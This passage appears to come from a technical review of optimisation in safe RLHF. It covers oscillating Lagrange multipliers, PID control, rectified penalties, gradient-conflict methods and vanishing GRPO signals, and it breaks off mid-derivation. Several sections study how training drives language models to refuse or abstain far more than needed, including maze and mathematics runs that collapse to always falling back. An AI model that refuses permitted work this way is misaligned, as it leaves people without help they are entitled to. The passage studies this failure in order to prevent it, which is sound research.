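Li and colleagues analyse products of this kind. If both sides take steps of size α at the same time, each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), where σ measures how strongly the two sides interact. This factor is always above 1, so the path spirals outwards. With ασ = 0.1, the distance grows by only half a per cent per update, but after 1,000 updates it is about 145 times as large, unless something such as the limits on probabilities stops the growth first.

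A KL term pulls the policy inwards, but not always strongly enough. Li and colleagues built a problem with one prompt and two responses in which the reference model was itself the best policy, with β = 0.05. Plain updates with a fairly large step kept oscillating around it. One reason is that the KL term changes only the policy's side of the problem. For any fixed policy, the Lagrangian is still a straight line in λ, so its lowest point is at zero if the policy meets the limit and at the maximum permitted value if it doesn't. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a bang-bang response and point out that rewarding randomness in the policy doesn't remove it. They replace the straight line with a curved function, which requires a short numerical search for each new multiplier. In all six settings they tested, the average cost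 ended within its limit.

Standard convergence theorems allow these oscillations because they concern averages over the whole run. Developers release the last model, so they need a guarantee about the last iterate. Li and colleagues obtain one with optimistic updates, in which the algorithm predicts where the policy and the multiplier are heading and uses the prediction for each to correct the other's step. If the algorithm can adjust response probabilities directly, the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on how inexact the policy updates are.

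They also tested the method on Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models from the original Safe RLHF project. The optimistic version met the safety limit, while the plain version ended with worse safety. But they had deliberately chosen large step sizes to make the plain version unstable. The experiment is good evidence that optimism helps when training oscillates, but we can learn little from it about how often developers' runs oscillate at ordinary step sizes.

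### Controllers and augmented Lagrangians

Engineers who design thermostats and autopilots know this kind of oscillation well. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the usual multiplier is what control engineers call an integral controller: it responds to the accumulated violation and to nothing else. They added two terms:

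λ = max(0, K_P · violation + K_I · accumulated violation + K_D · recent rise in cost).

The proportional term, with gain K_P, reacts as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and stops when the cost no longer does. The derivative term, with gain K_D, raises λ while the cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit. A controller with all three terms is a PID controller, and one without the derivative term is a PI controller.

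*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves how closely PI control matches the augmented Lagrangian method. This link explained the damping in the cosine example. When the constraint is an equality and the policy takes one gradient step per multiplier update, the two methods produce the same sequence of policies. For limits of the form "at most d", the sequences differ, but both methods can settle at the same points. With enough damping and small enough steps, these points are exactly the well-behaved local solutions of the constrained problem.

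Li and colleagues' result also connects the remedies. In their language-model experiment, they replaced the current violation gₜ in the multiplier update with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, which is gₜ plus its latest change. This is a PI update on the logarithm of λ.

The squared penalty in the augmented Lagrangian breaks the tie in the three-policy example. At λ = 1, the score of a policy that complies with probability p and otherwise refuses becomes

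3 − (k/2) · (10p − 3)²,

where k is the strength of the penalty. This is highest at p = 0.3 and nowhere else. So damping stops the flipping, but it stops at the 70/30 mixture, because the squared term depends on average cost and the mixture's average is exactly 3. If the model could choose only among the three pure policies, the careful answer would win at λ = 1 for every k above about 0.11.

The guarantee is also only local, so the best feasible policy in its neighbourhood may still be much worse than a distant one. More damping reduces oscillation, but too much slows training, and the right amount depends on properties of the solution that nobody knows beforehand. The equivalence also fails when the policy takes several gradient steps per multiplier update, as it does in Safe RLHF, because every step after the first is gradient ascent on the ordinary Lagrangian. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien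 recommend adding the squared penalty explicitly in that case.

### What benchmarks of multiplier tuning have found

Tests outside language models suggest that no single update rule is reliably best. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* reports a new state of the art for PID control on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The later *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain updates, even after considerable tuning. On one task, in which a simulated car has to reach a goal, PID lowered the average safety cost from 16.65 to 13.72 but raised the threshold for the worst one per cent of runs from 64 to 83.

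Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 2,480 policies on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. For each task, they first swept 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between reward and cost, then compared the best fixed weight with plain and PID updates at two cost limits. The average final costs on the four navigation tasks were as follows.

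| Task | Plain, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Plain, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.61 | 4.10 | 19.94 | 23.37 |
| Goal | 9.06 | 27.47 | 25.52 | 30.84 |
| Button | 7.78 | 15.56 | 26.73 | 24.85 |
| Push | 8.88 | 10.68 | 25.35 | 20.36 |

At the strict limit, plain updates met the target on all four tasks and PID on only one. At the looser limit, PID met it on three tasks, while plain updates met it on one and narrowly missed on the others. A developer who tested only one limit would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which method works better. The comparison isn't quite fair to PID, since Spoor and colleagues used the same gains throughout and set the derivative gain to zero, which makes it a PI controller. Still, retuning the gains for each task would remove much of the benefit of an automatic multiplier.

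The sweep of fixed weights also helps to separate a bad update rule from a hard task. On the Button task with a limit of 10, plain updates kept the cost down but earned a reward of only 0.47, compared with 5.59 at the looser limit. The best fixed weight did no better, with a reward of 0.28 and a cost of 11.39. The poor result therefore probably reflects how little reward is available at the limit of 10, at least to this training algorithm, rather than a multiplier that grew too large.

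Researchers continue to propose new controllers. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that affect the cost and compensates for them, with plain and PID updates as special cases. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) has the multiplier accumulate the difference between the penalty currently in force and the stored one, instead of raw violations. Noise is part of the difficulty. Ramirez and colleagues note that when training estimates the cost from small batches, the multiplier follows a noisy signal and tends to fluctuate, and that the remedies add settings to tune.

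### Rectified penalties

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) avoids an unstable multiplier by using a fixed weight w instead and penalising only the cost above the limit. This rectified penalty earlier made the careful answer the best of the three pure policies.

They prove that an exact maximiser earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy and exceeds the limit by at most ε, provided that w is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. The argument takes two lines. The maximiser scores at least as well as the best feasible policy, which pays no penalty, so its reward must be at least as high. And its penalty can't exceed the extra reward it earns, which is at most R_max if rewards are never negative. (If rewards can have either sign, the difference can be as large as 2R_max, and the required weight doubles.)

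In the three-policy example, this rule would require w = 100 to keep the excess to at most 0.1, but any w above 1 is enough. The best mixture then complies exactly 30 per cent of the time, and no other policy ties with it. The penalty therefore breaks the tie without a flipping multiplier, but it also produces the 70/30 mixture because it applies to the average cost.

If the penalty were applied to each response separately, the careful answer would score best for every w above 1.07 even with mixtures allowed, as it does among the pure policies. Pandit and colleagues considered enforcing the limit on every sample but decided against it, on the grounds that guarding against the worst possible response makes training brittle. Penalizing the excess cost of each sampled response is milder, since it still averages over responses, and might be a reasonable compromise.

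In practice they use a moderate fixed weight, chosen by experiment. Their comparison with Safe RLHF changes both the cost model and the penalty, so it can't show how much of any improvement comes from the penalty.

### Stopping above the limit

The theorem about rectified penalties concerns exact maximisers, and gradient training can stop elsewhere. Above the limit, the gradient of the rectified objective is

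∇R − w · ∇C.

Training stops where the gradient of the penalized objective is zero, which means ∇C = ∇R/w, even if the policy is still too harmful. Increasing w does not always prevent this, because as w grows, the condition requires only that the gradient of the cost be close to zero. A local minimum of the cost meets that requirement however large w is, even if its cost is above the limit. Such a point is called an infeasible stationary point. No small change makes the policy safer, although a safe policy exists further away.

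A model with a single parameter x is enough to show it. Let

C(x) = 4(x² − 1)² + x + 3 and R(x) = 2 − x,

with a cost limit of 3. The cost has two valleys, one near x = −1 with a cost of about 2 and one near x = 1 with a cost of about 4. Between them is a ridge where the cost reaches 7. The best feasible choice is x ≈ −1.25, with a reward of 3.25 and a cost of 3. Training that starts at x = 1 with w = 10 and small steps stops at x ≈ 0.96, with a reward of 1.04 and a cost of 3.98. Raising w to 1,000 moves x only to 0.97 and leaves the cost at 3.98. This policy is worse than the best feasible one on both counts, and a heavier penalty holds it more firmly in place.

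Adjusting the multiplier during training doesn't solve the problem either. The cost stays about 0.98 above the limit, so with a step size of 0.1, λ grows by about 0.1 every round without end. This growth doesn't prove that the limit is impossible to meet, because training may be unable to reach the policies that meet it. Restarting from a model that refuses more often would help distinguish the two cases.

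It is uncertain whether language models get stuck in this way. They could not if training adjusted response probabilities directly, because expected cost is linear in those probabilities and a linear function has no local minima above its global minimum. Any such local minimum must come from how a network's parameters determine its responses. Getting stuck also seems less likely in safety training than in robotics, because making refusals slightly more probable usually lowers the cost. A model that can already refuse some requests can therefore get below the cost limit by refusing more, but this can also lead it to refuse far more than it should.

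## What gradient conflict does and does not explain

A single set of parameters produces all of a model's responses, so a training step that makes the model more helpful can also make it more harmful. Researchers call this gradient conflict and measure it by the cosine of the angle between two gradients,

cos φ = (g_R · g_S) / (‖g_R‖ · ‖g_S‖),

where g_R is the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward fastest, and g_S is the direction that lowers expected cost fastest. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions coincide, and −1 means that they are exactly opposed. Any negative value counts as conflict, because a small step along either gradient then worsens the other score.

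If the reward gradient is g_R = (1, 0) and the safety gradient is g_S = (−1, 0.2), their cosine is −0.98. With a penalty weight of 1, training follows their sum, (0, 0.2), which is about a fifth as long as either gradient. The inner product of this step with each gradient gives the rate at which the corresponding score improves. The reward does not change, and the cost falls at a rate of 0.04, which is 26 times slower than the rate of 1.04 if training followed g_S alone.

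### Why training can halt with both scores poor

If the weighted gradients cancel completely, training stops at a Pareto-stationary point. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning*, define such a point by the condition

α · g_R + (1 − α) · g_S = 0 for some α from 0 to 1.

With two losses, a point is Pareto-stationary if the gradients are exactly opposed or if one of them is zero. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, but the reverse is guaranteed only when all the losses are convex, and a neural network's losses are not.

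In the earlier one-parameter model with two cost valleys, training stopped at such a point. Lowering the parameter slightly from there raises both reward and cost, and raising it lowers both, so no small step improves one without worsening the other. Yet the other valley contains a policy with higher reward and lower cost.

The cosine between the two gradients is −1 both when a run finds the best available compromise and when it is stuck in a worse local optimum, so it does not distinguish success from this failure. At a good compromise between two smooth objectives, the gradients are exactly opposed (unless one is zero), since otherwise some small step would improve both scores.

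### How MGDA and PCGrad change the step

Two well-known algorithms compute the gradients separately and combine them so that no objective loses. Désidéri published the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) in 2012, and *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted it to deep networks. At each step, MGDA finds the weight α between 0 and 1 that minimises

‖α · g_R + (1 − α) · g_S‖².

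If the minimum is zero, the parameters are Pareto-stationary and MGDA stops. Otherwise, MGDA moves the parameters along the resulting combination, a direction that improves both objectives.

PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. It leaves gradients alone unless their inner product is negative. If it is, PCGrad replaces g_R with

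g_R − (g_R · g_S / ‖g_S‖²) · g_S,

which removes the part of g_R that opposes g_S. It changes g_S in the same way, using the original g_R, and adds the two results.

For the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0.2), the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Step | Rate of reward gain | Rate of cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.040 |
| MGDA | (0.010, 0.099) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
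| PCGrad | (0.038, 0.392) | 0.038 | 0.040 |

MGDA and PCGrad both find a direction that improves both scores, but progress is slow. The best balanced step of length 1 improves each score at a rate of only 0.10, compared with about 1 for a step of the same length along that score's own gradient.

Each method can also stall where plain training would not. MGDA, for example, gives the most weight to the shortest gradient. If g_R = (0.01, 0) and g_S = (0, 1), the gradients do not conflict, and following their plain sum lowers the cost at a rate of 1. MGDA gives almost all the weight to g_R and lowers the cost at a rate of 0.0001.

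PCGrad stops wherever the gradients are exactly opposed, because each projection is then zero. Yu and colleagues prove that on convex problems with two tasks, PCGrad ends either at the optimum or at such a point. They expect the noise in small training batches to prevent exact opposition in practice. But suppose a model can only refuse or comply, with the same scores as in the three-policy example. Reward and cost are then equal for every response, so the gradients are always exactly opposed. PCGrad would not change a model that complies 80 per cent of the time. Raising the multiplier would not help, because it lengthens g_S without changing its direction.

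Improving both averages can also be the wrong goal. In the full three-policy example, let q be the probability of the careful answer. Then

R − C = −0.5 · q,

because refusing and complying have equal reward and cost, while the careful answer costs 0.5 more than it earns. Any step that raises R and lowers C must therefore lower q. A method that always improves both average scores would train the careful answer away, leaving a mixture of refusing and complying.

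### When conflict is harmful

Yu and colleagues hypothesise that gradient conflict does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the objective curves sharply. They call this combination of three conditions the "tragic triad". They do not claim that conflict is harmful by itself, and point out that following the average gradient should still minimise the average loss.

A one-dimensional case shows why curvature matters. Suppose the reward gradient is 10, the safety gradient is −1, and the reward curve bends downwards with a curvature of 100. The summed gradient is 9, so a learning rate of 0.02 gives a step of 0.18. From the gradient alone, reward would rise by 1.8, but curvature reduces that gain by 1.62 to 0.18, which exactly offsets the loss in safety. At the new point the summed gradient is −9, so training alternates between the two points forever.

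Halving the learning rate solves this problem in one step. The main theorem about PCGrad's advantage has a similar limitation. It gives conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves a lower total loss than one plain gradient step. One condition is a learning rate of at least 2/ℓ, where ℓ is a lower bound on the curvature, and at that rate a plain step no longer lowers the total loss. In the cases the theorem covers, a lower learning rate might therefore work as well as PCGrad.

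The experiments are more favourable. On a benchmark of ten simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad learned all ten, while a single policy trained in the ordinary way learned fewer than half. To test the explanation, Yu and colleagues trained a policy on two tasks, reaching and pressing a button, and tracked the gradients for the first 100 iterations. The harmful conditions were common before the policy began to solve the second task and became less common as PCGrad started to solve it. This links the conditions to slow early learning, but it is little evidence about where a long run ends up.

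### Plateaus from neglected skills

Reinforcement learning has a further problem because the policy generates its own training data. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies this using an example with two situations and two actions, where each situation has a different correct action. In safety training, the situations could be a harmless question, which the model should answer, and a dangerous request, which it should refuse. The policy has one parameter for each situation and a third shared by both situations, which acts like a general tendency to refuse.

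Let J₁ be the probability of answering the harmless question and J₂ the probability of refusing the dangerous request. Write a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). Under policy-gradient training with very small steps, the two skills change at the rates

dJ₁/dt = 2a² − ab and dJ₂/dt = 2b² − ab.

The subtracted term comes from the shared parameter. Suppose the model answers harmless questions only 5 per cent of the time but refuses dangerous requests half the time. Then J₂ rises at a rate of 0.113 while J₁ falls at a rate of 0.007, so training improves the stronger skill and makes the weaker one worse.

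Once refusing is nearly perfect, its gradient fades and the model can start learning to answer. By then it rarely samples an answer, so it has little to learn from. With J₁ = 0.01 and J₂ = 0.99, total performance improves about 640 times more slowly than with both at 0.5. In simulations that started from poor policies, about 20 per cent of runs hit a plateau where the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less. With eight situations, the model often learned the last few skills one at a time, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before.

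Gradient conflict pushed the policy towards the plateau, but a shortage of useful samples kept it there. The cosine between the two gradients is −0.5 at every point in this problem, whichever method trains the policy, yet the plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues trained the same policy on the correct actions instead of actions it had sampled. This changed the factor J₁(1 − J₁) in the gradient to 1 − J₁, so a skill with a success rate of 1 per cent received a learning signal 100 times as strong. The plateaus also disappeared when the actions came from uniform random exploration.

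Gradient conflict could produce a model that refuses too much, but that model would fail only at being helpful, not at being safe. The mechanism also requires a model that rarely shows one of the two skills, whereas safety training usually starts from a model that can already answer questions. Schaul and colleagues say that plateaus do not occur everywhere in deep reinforcement learning, and suggest that common training techniques may prevent them. They recommend checking for the problem by training a separate network on each skill from the same fixed data.

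### The dispute over special optimisers

In 2022, two research groups questioned whether methods such as PCGrad help at all. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues trained on the plain sum of the losses with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques. This matched or beat the special optimisers in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Their analysis suggests that the special optimisers work partly as regularisers, which limit overfitting, so comparing them with an unregularised sum would overstate their benefit. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues ran large experiments on language and vision tasks and found no improvement beyond what training on a weighted average of the losses could achieve.

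Neither result shows that conflict is rare. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) measured conflict directly, as the share of gradient pairs with a negative cosine in each pass through the data. Frequent conflict early in training was associated with poor models, but infrequent conflict was not a reliable sign of a good one. Conflict often increased towards the end of training while the loss kept falling. This is expected when a run approaches a compromise between the objectives, because the gradients have to cancel there.

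The learning rate affected the amount of conflict much more than model size did, even though larger models gained more from learning several tasks together. Royer and colleagues conclude that detecting and removing conflict at every step may be unnecessary.

They also compared final accuracy on two image benchmarks. In DomainNet, a model classifies images from six sources, such as photographs and sketches, and in CelebA, it identifies features of faces. CAGrad is another conflict-aware optimiser. The tuned weights come from automatic searches.

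| Method | DomainNet, smaller model | CelebA, six-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 46.78% | 91.23% |
| Tuned weights | 48.01% | 91.28% |
| PCGrad | 42.78% | 91.18% |
| CAGrad | 42.82% | 91.27% |

The CelebA differences are too small to favour any method. The DomainNet results look worse for the special optimisers, but Royer and colleagues caution that those optimisers were not designed for learning one task from several sources. They also acknowledge that weighted sums can miss concave parts of a Pareto front, but did not find this to be a problem in practice.

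Zhu and colleagues argue for removing conflict more thoroughly. They point out that with three or more tasks, PCGrad's final step can still conflict with one of the original gradients, depending on the order in which it processes them. Their method removes from each conflicting gradient every component along the others. In a two-dimensional test, plain gradient descent failed to get through a narrow valley from two of three starting points, while their method reached the Pareto set from all three. With two tasks and no reweighting, however, their method is identical to PCGrad, so fixing the ordering problem makes no difference to training with one reward and one cost.

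Jung, Kang and Han (2026), in *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning*, found that gradient conflict can indicate useful training data. They studied how to choose images to annotate for a model learning several vision tasks. Among 1,000 images, those with stronger conflict tended to lower the loss more when the model trained on them, even with PCGrad turned off. Selecting images to avoid conflict gave worse results than ignoring conflict. They still use PCGrad to manage conflict during training, but they reject conflict as a reason to discard data. In safety training, the analogous examples might be borderline requests, where a model has the most to learn about when to refuse and when to help.

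### Tests on helpful and harmless language models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, tested several of these ideas on Mistral-7B, using the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. Their algorithm, GAPO, rescales the gradients and then applies MGDA, so that a short gradient no longer dominates. In the simplest version, it divides each gradient by its length. With two objectives, the shortest combination of the rescaled gradients is always their plain average. GAPO is then equivalent to penalty training in which the weight changes at every step to

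w = ‖g_R‖ / ‖g_S‖.

Li and colleagues calculated the gradients for this weighting from the last layer only, to save memory. They compared GAPO with Safe RLHF, unscaled MGDA, training on one score alone, and Fast RL, which adapts the weights on the rewards. The harmlessness score is the cost with its sign reversed.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
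| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.79% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |

The harmlessness-only model refuses most prompts. The objective is at fault rather than the optimiser, since the model has the highest harmlessness score in the table and nothing in its training rewarded helpfulness. A very large penalty weight would lead to similar behaviour.

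The Safe RLHF result is more troubling because GAPO did better on both scores. Li and colleagues suspect that the multiplier fell quickly because the starting model nearly met the safety limit. That would explain the low harmlessness score but not the low helpfulness score, since a small multiplier lets training optimize mainly for reward. The GAPO policy has a lower average cost than the Safe RLHF policy, so it would also have met any average cost limit that the Safe RLHF policy met. Unless the GAPO policy diverged much further from the reference model, the Safe RLHF run failed to find a better feasible policy.

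Gradient conflict may not be why penalty-weighted training fails. Fast RL changes only the weights on the rewards, yet it came close to MGDA on both scores. Li and colleagues trained models for different user preferences. A version of GAPO with fixed preferences did better than a weighted sum of rewards when the preferences were fairly balanced, but slightly worse when they strongly favoured one score. This version rescales and adds the gradients without removing any conflict. Better balance between the two objectives could therefore account for most of the gains.

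*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids computing a separate gradient for each objective because this takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters. Its method, PAMA, sets negative advantages to zero and chooses the weights from the advantages, which takes almost no computation. For a single response, this means using its smallest advantage, so the response becomes more likely only if it beats the baseline on every objective.

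Applied response by response, this rule would never change the policy in the three-policy example. Refusing never has an above-average reward, and complying never has a below-average cost. The careful answer would qualify only if the average reward were below 2.5 and the average cost above 3, but the two averages never differ by more than 0.5. He and Maghsudi guarantee only that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, which may be a poor policy.

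In experiments on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters, PAMA was more stable than a fixed weighted sum and a lower-compute form of MGDA. The largest experiment trained LLaMA-2 7B to give responses that were harmless and as long as possible. PAMA steadily improved both scores, the weighted sum settled at a lower level, and MGDA fluctuated strongly. But length is a poor substitute for helpfulness, since a long answer can still avoid the question.

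### Conflict in preference data

Some methods train directly on pairs of responses without fitting a reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate DPO loss for each objective and combines the gradients with a modified version of CAGrad. CAGrad starts from the weighted gradient and searches within a limited distance of it for the step that most helps the worst-served objective. The paper's method, RACO, also prevents this correction from giving any objective more weight than the user chose.

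In the summarisation data, the better summary is also the longer one in 60 per cent of the 92,858 pairs, so the labels for quality and conciseness conflict. The two DPO gradients for such a pair point in exactly opposite directions. At the start of training they are also equal in magnitude, so they cancel when weighted equally. This is correct because the combined loss on that pair is already at its minimum. The pairs whose labels agree then determine the first training step.

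Chen and colleagues prove that RACO can settle only where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Plain training on that loss can stop at the same points, so the theorem does not show that RACO escapes bad ones. It also does not show that RACO is faster than plain training. RACO's correction has a strength c between 0 and 1, and it makes the upper bound on the squared gradient 1/(1 − c²) times as large as it would be without the correction. That factor is about 1.2 for the setting they used with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 2.8 for the one they used with the base models.

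RACO performed better in tests than the bound suggests. In the summarisation tests, it gave better trade-offs than two other methods, one of which was a plain weighted sum of DPO losses. In a safety test with four versions of Qwen and Gemma, a GPT-5.1 judge that prioritised harmlessness compared RACO's responses with those of the same two methods. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53 and 77 per cent of comparisons. With equal weights, it won between 47 and 71 per cent, and three of the eight win rates were below half. The plain sum differs from RACO only in how it handles conflict, so these results are the most direct evidence from language models that handling conflict can help.

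### Opposed neurons in reward models

Conflict can also arise before policy training, when one reward model has to learn both helpfulness and harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova looked for this conflict in their 54 reward models. For each objective, they identified the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest average activation on relevant data. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. The overlap was about 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for random sets.

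In the models trained on both objectives, switching off the neurons shared by the two objectives lowered accuracy by 10.0 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on either type of task.

Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from a helpfulness-only or harmlessness-only model into a mixed one. They scored the two effects as 1 if both changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, so the shared neurons seem to carry opposed information for the two objectives. The evidence is much weaker on helpfulness tasks, where the average was −0.039.

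Separate reward and cost models, as in Safe RLHF, avoid this kind of interference in the scores, although training the policy still requires combining the two scores. Mixed models also gave scores closer to zero than the specialised models did, even when they ranked responses correctly. In training with a KL term, halving every difference in reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL coefficient β, so weak scores leave the policy closer to the reference model.

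### Measuring conflict where training stops

The main results of these language-model studies do not include the cosine between the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients when training stopped. Li and colleagues report scores, as do He and Maghsudi. Chen and colleagues also plot the correction weights during training, which show how the algorithm responded to the gradients but not whether conflict would have stopped a run without the correction. Tanwar and Atanasova study reward models, so their work involves no policy that could get stuck.

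A developer could test a stalled run by computing both gradients on a large batch of prompts, with the KL term included in the reward, and then calculating

‖g_R + w · g_S‖ / (‖g_R‖ + w · ‖g_S‖).

In the opening example this ratio is about 0.1, so the gradients cancel about 90 per cent of their combined length. Measuring it requires a large batch because noise can hide the true angle between the gradients. A ratio near zero while both gradients are still large would confirm that conflict between the objectives is limiting progress on both.

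Finding that the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients cancel would not show that the policy is bad, because they also cancel at a good compromise. The developer would also need to find a policy that scores better on both measures used in training, perhaps by restarting from a different model or using a different optimiser. If each gradient is close to zero on its own, as can happen when every sampled response is a refusal, conflict is not needed to explain why training stopped.

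## When refusing removes the training signal

Training can also stall when the gradients don't oppose each other. Policy-gradient training relies on differences between the scores of sampled responses. If nearly every sample is a refusal, those differences disappear, even when a careful answer would score higher.

### Eight refusals in a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often eight. The advantage of response i, which has score sᵢ, is

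Aᵢ = (sᵢ − m) / d_s,

where m is the group's average score and d_s its standard deviation. If all eight responses are refusals with a score of 0, every numerator is 0 and so is every advantage. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The scores for that prompt then contribute nothing to the update.

Take the three-policy example with a penalty weight of 0.5, and suppose that the model no longer complies fully with dangerous requests. It refuses 99.9 per cent of the time and answers carefully 0.1 per cent of the time. The careful answer scores 2.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 1, which beats the refusal's 0. But the chance that a group of eight contains at least one careful answer is only

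1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8 per cent,

or one group in 125. Even with groups of 256, about 77 per cent contain nothing but refusals. When a careful answer does turn up among seven refusals, its advantage is 2.65 and each refusal's is −0.38, so the update points the right way. It just happens very rarely.

Sampling more responses reduces the noise, but the expected gradient is also small. Like the gradient in the plateaus that Schaul and colleagues studied, it contains the factor q(1 − q), where q is now the probability of a careful answer. At q = 0.001 this factor is about 250 times smaller than at q = 0.5.

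Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most the standard deviation of the score to the power 2/3, times a constant that depends on the network and the length of the response. The bound holds however far the average score is from the best possible one, and a similar result covers PPO, another common algorithm. A model that phrases its refusals in many different ways can therefore still have almost no gradient if they all get nearly the same score.

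With GPT-2 and T5, Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of seven text-generation datasets. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and bonuses for randomness did not solve the problem. A short phase of imitating good responses worked better, because imitation can raise the probability of a response the model almost never samples. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after imitation on 1 per cent of the inputs reached 96 per cent of the reward it reached after imitation on all of them. *CHASE* (2026) reports near-zero GRPO signals in safety-trained models for the same reason and adds an imitation phase with equal numbers of harmful and benign examples.

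Learned reward and cost models rarely give two refusals exactly the same score, so a group of refusals may still provide some signal in practice. But that signal only compares one refusal with another. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences, so scores between −0.01 and 0.01 produce the same advantages as scores a thousand times larger. Training can therefore keep refining the wording of refusals without ever finding the careful answer.

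### Models that learn to give up

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, show the trap in three kinds of task. A success earns 1, an error earns 0, and a safe fallback, such as writing "I don't know", earns an amount c between the two. Suppose that c is 0.4 and that an untrained model succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts. Falling back then earns more on average than attempting the task, even though the model might succeed 80 per cent of the time with practice. Training therefore makes attempts rare, and the model no longer gets the practice it needs to improve.

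In a maze with an easily reached safe square, both GRPO and RLOO (which uses the average of the other responses as its baseline) soon produced a harmless but useless policy that always went to the safe square at c = 0.4. With RLOO, the policy stopped using the safe square at c = 0.1, kept some successes but soon plateaued at 0.2, and collapsed at every tested value from 0.3 upwards. Bonuses for randomness did not help. On mathematics problems, RLOO with c = 0.4 trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to abstain from every training question. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO ended with no successes and no errors.

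Arora and colleagues propose a different objective,

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error)).

The gradient of log P, where P is the probability of success, is the gradient of P divided by P. This division offsets the shrinking of the gradient when success is rare. With this objective, the mathematics model answered 21 per cent of its training questions correctly and abstained from 58 per cent. The best Minesweeper model succeeded in 77.4 per cent of games and made an error in 6 per cent. It did better on both measures than a model trained with no reward for falling back.

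However, this objective cannot create missing samples. When every response in a group is a fallback, the published algorithm gives them all the same weight, and subtracting the group's average leaves each with zero. So the method is probably better at preventing a collapse than at reversing a complete one.

### Why the KL term stops pulling the model back

One might expect the KL term to rescue a model that refuses too much, since it penalises departures from a reference model that still answers. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why it may not. They study questions with checkable answers. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −k, and abstaining 0. If a model is right with probability q, answering has an expected score of

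(1 + k) · q − k,

which is positive only when q is above k/(1 + k). In their language-model runs this threshold is about 0.82, which corresponds to k = 4.5.

Their collapse condition is that answering every question loses points on average, meaning that the average q is below the threshold. Collapse also requires that the model can choose to abstain during training, and that different prompts share the parameters that control how readily it answers. In their training mixture, 80 per cent of questions were hard, with an estimated accuracy of 15 to 35 per cent, and 20 per cent were easy, with an accuracy of at least 90 per cent. With typical accuracies of 25 and 95 per cent, the expected score is −3.13 for answering a hard question and 0.73 for answering an easy one, for an average of −2.36 across the mixture. The hard questions reduce the model's shared tendency to answer, so it answers easy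 questions less often too. With a separate parameter for each prompt and a small β, training would end close to the correct rule.

To see what the KL term does, write the probability of answering as p = σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts, and let v₀ be its value in the reference model. The two forces on v are

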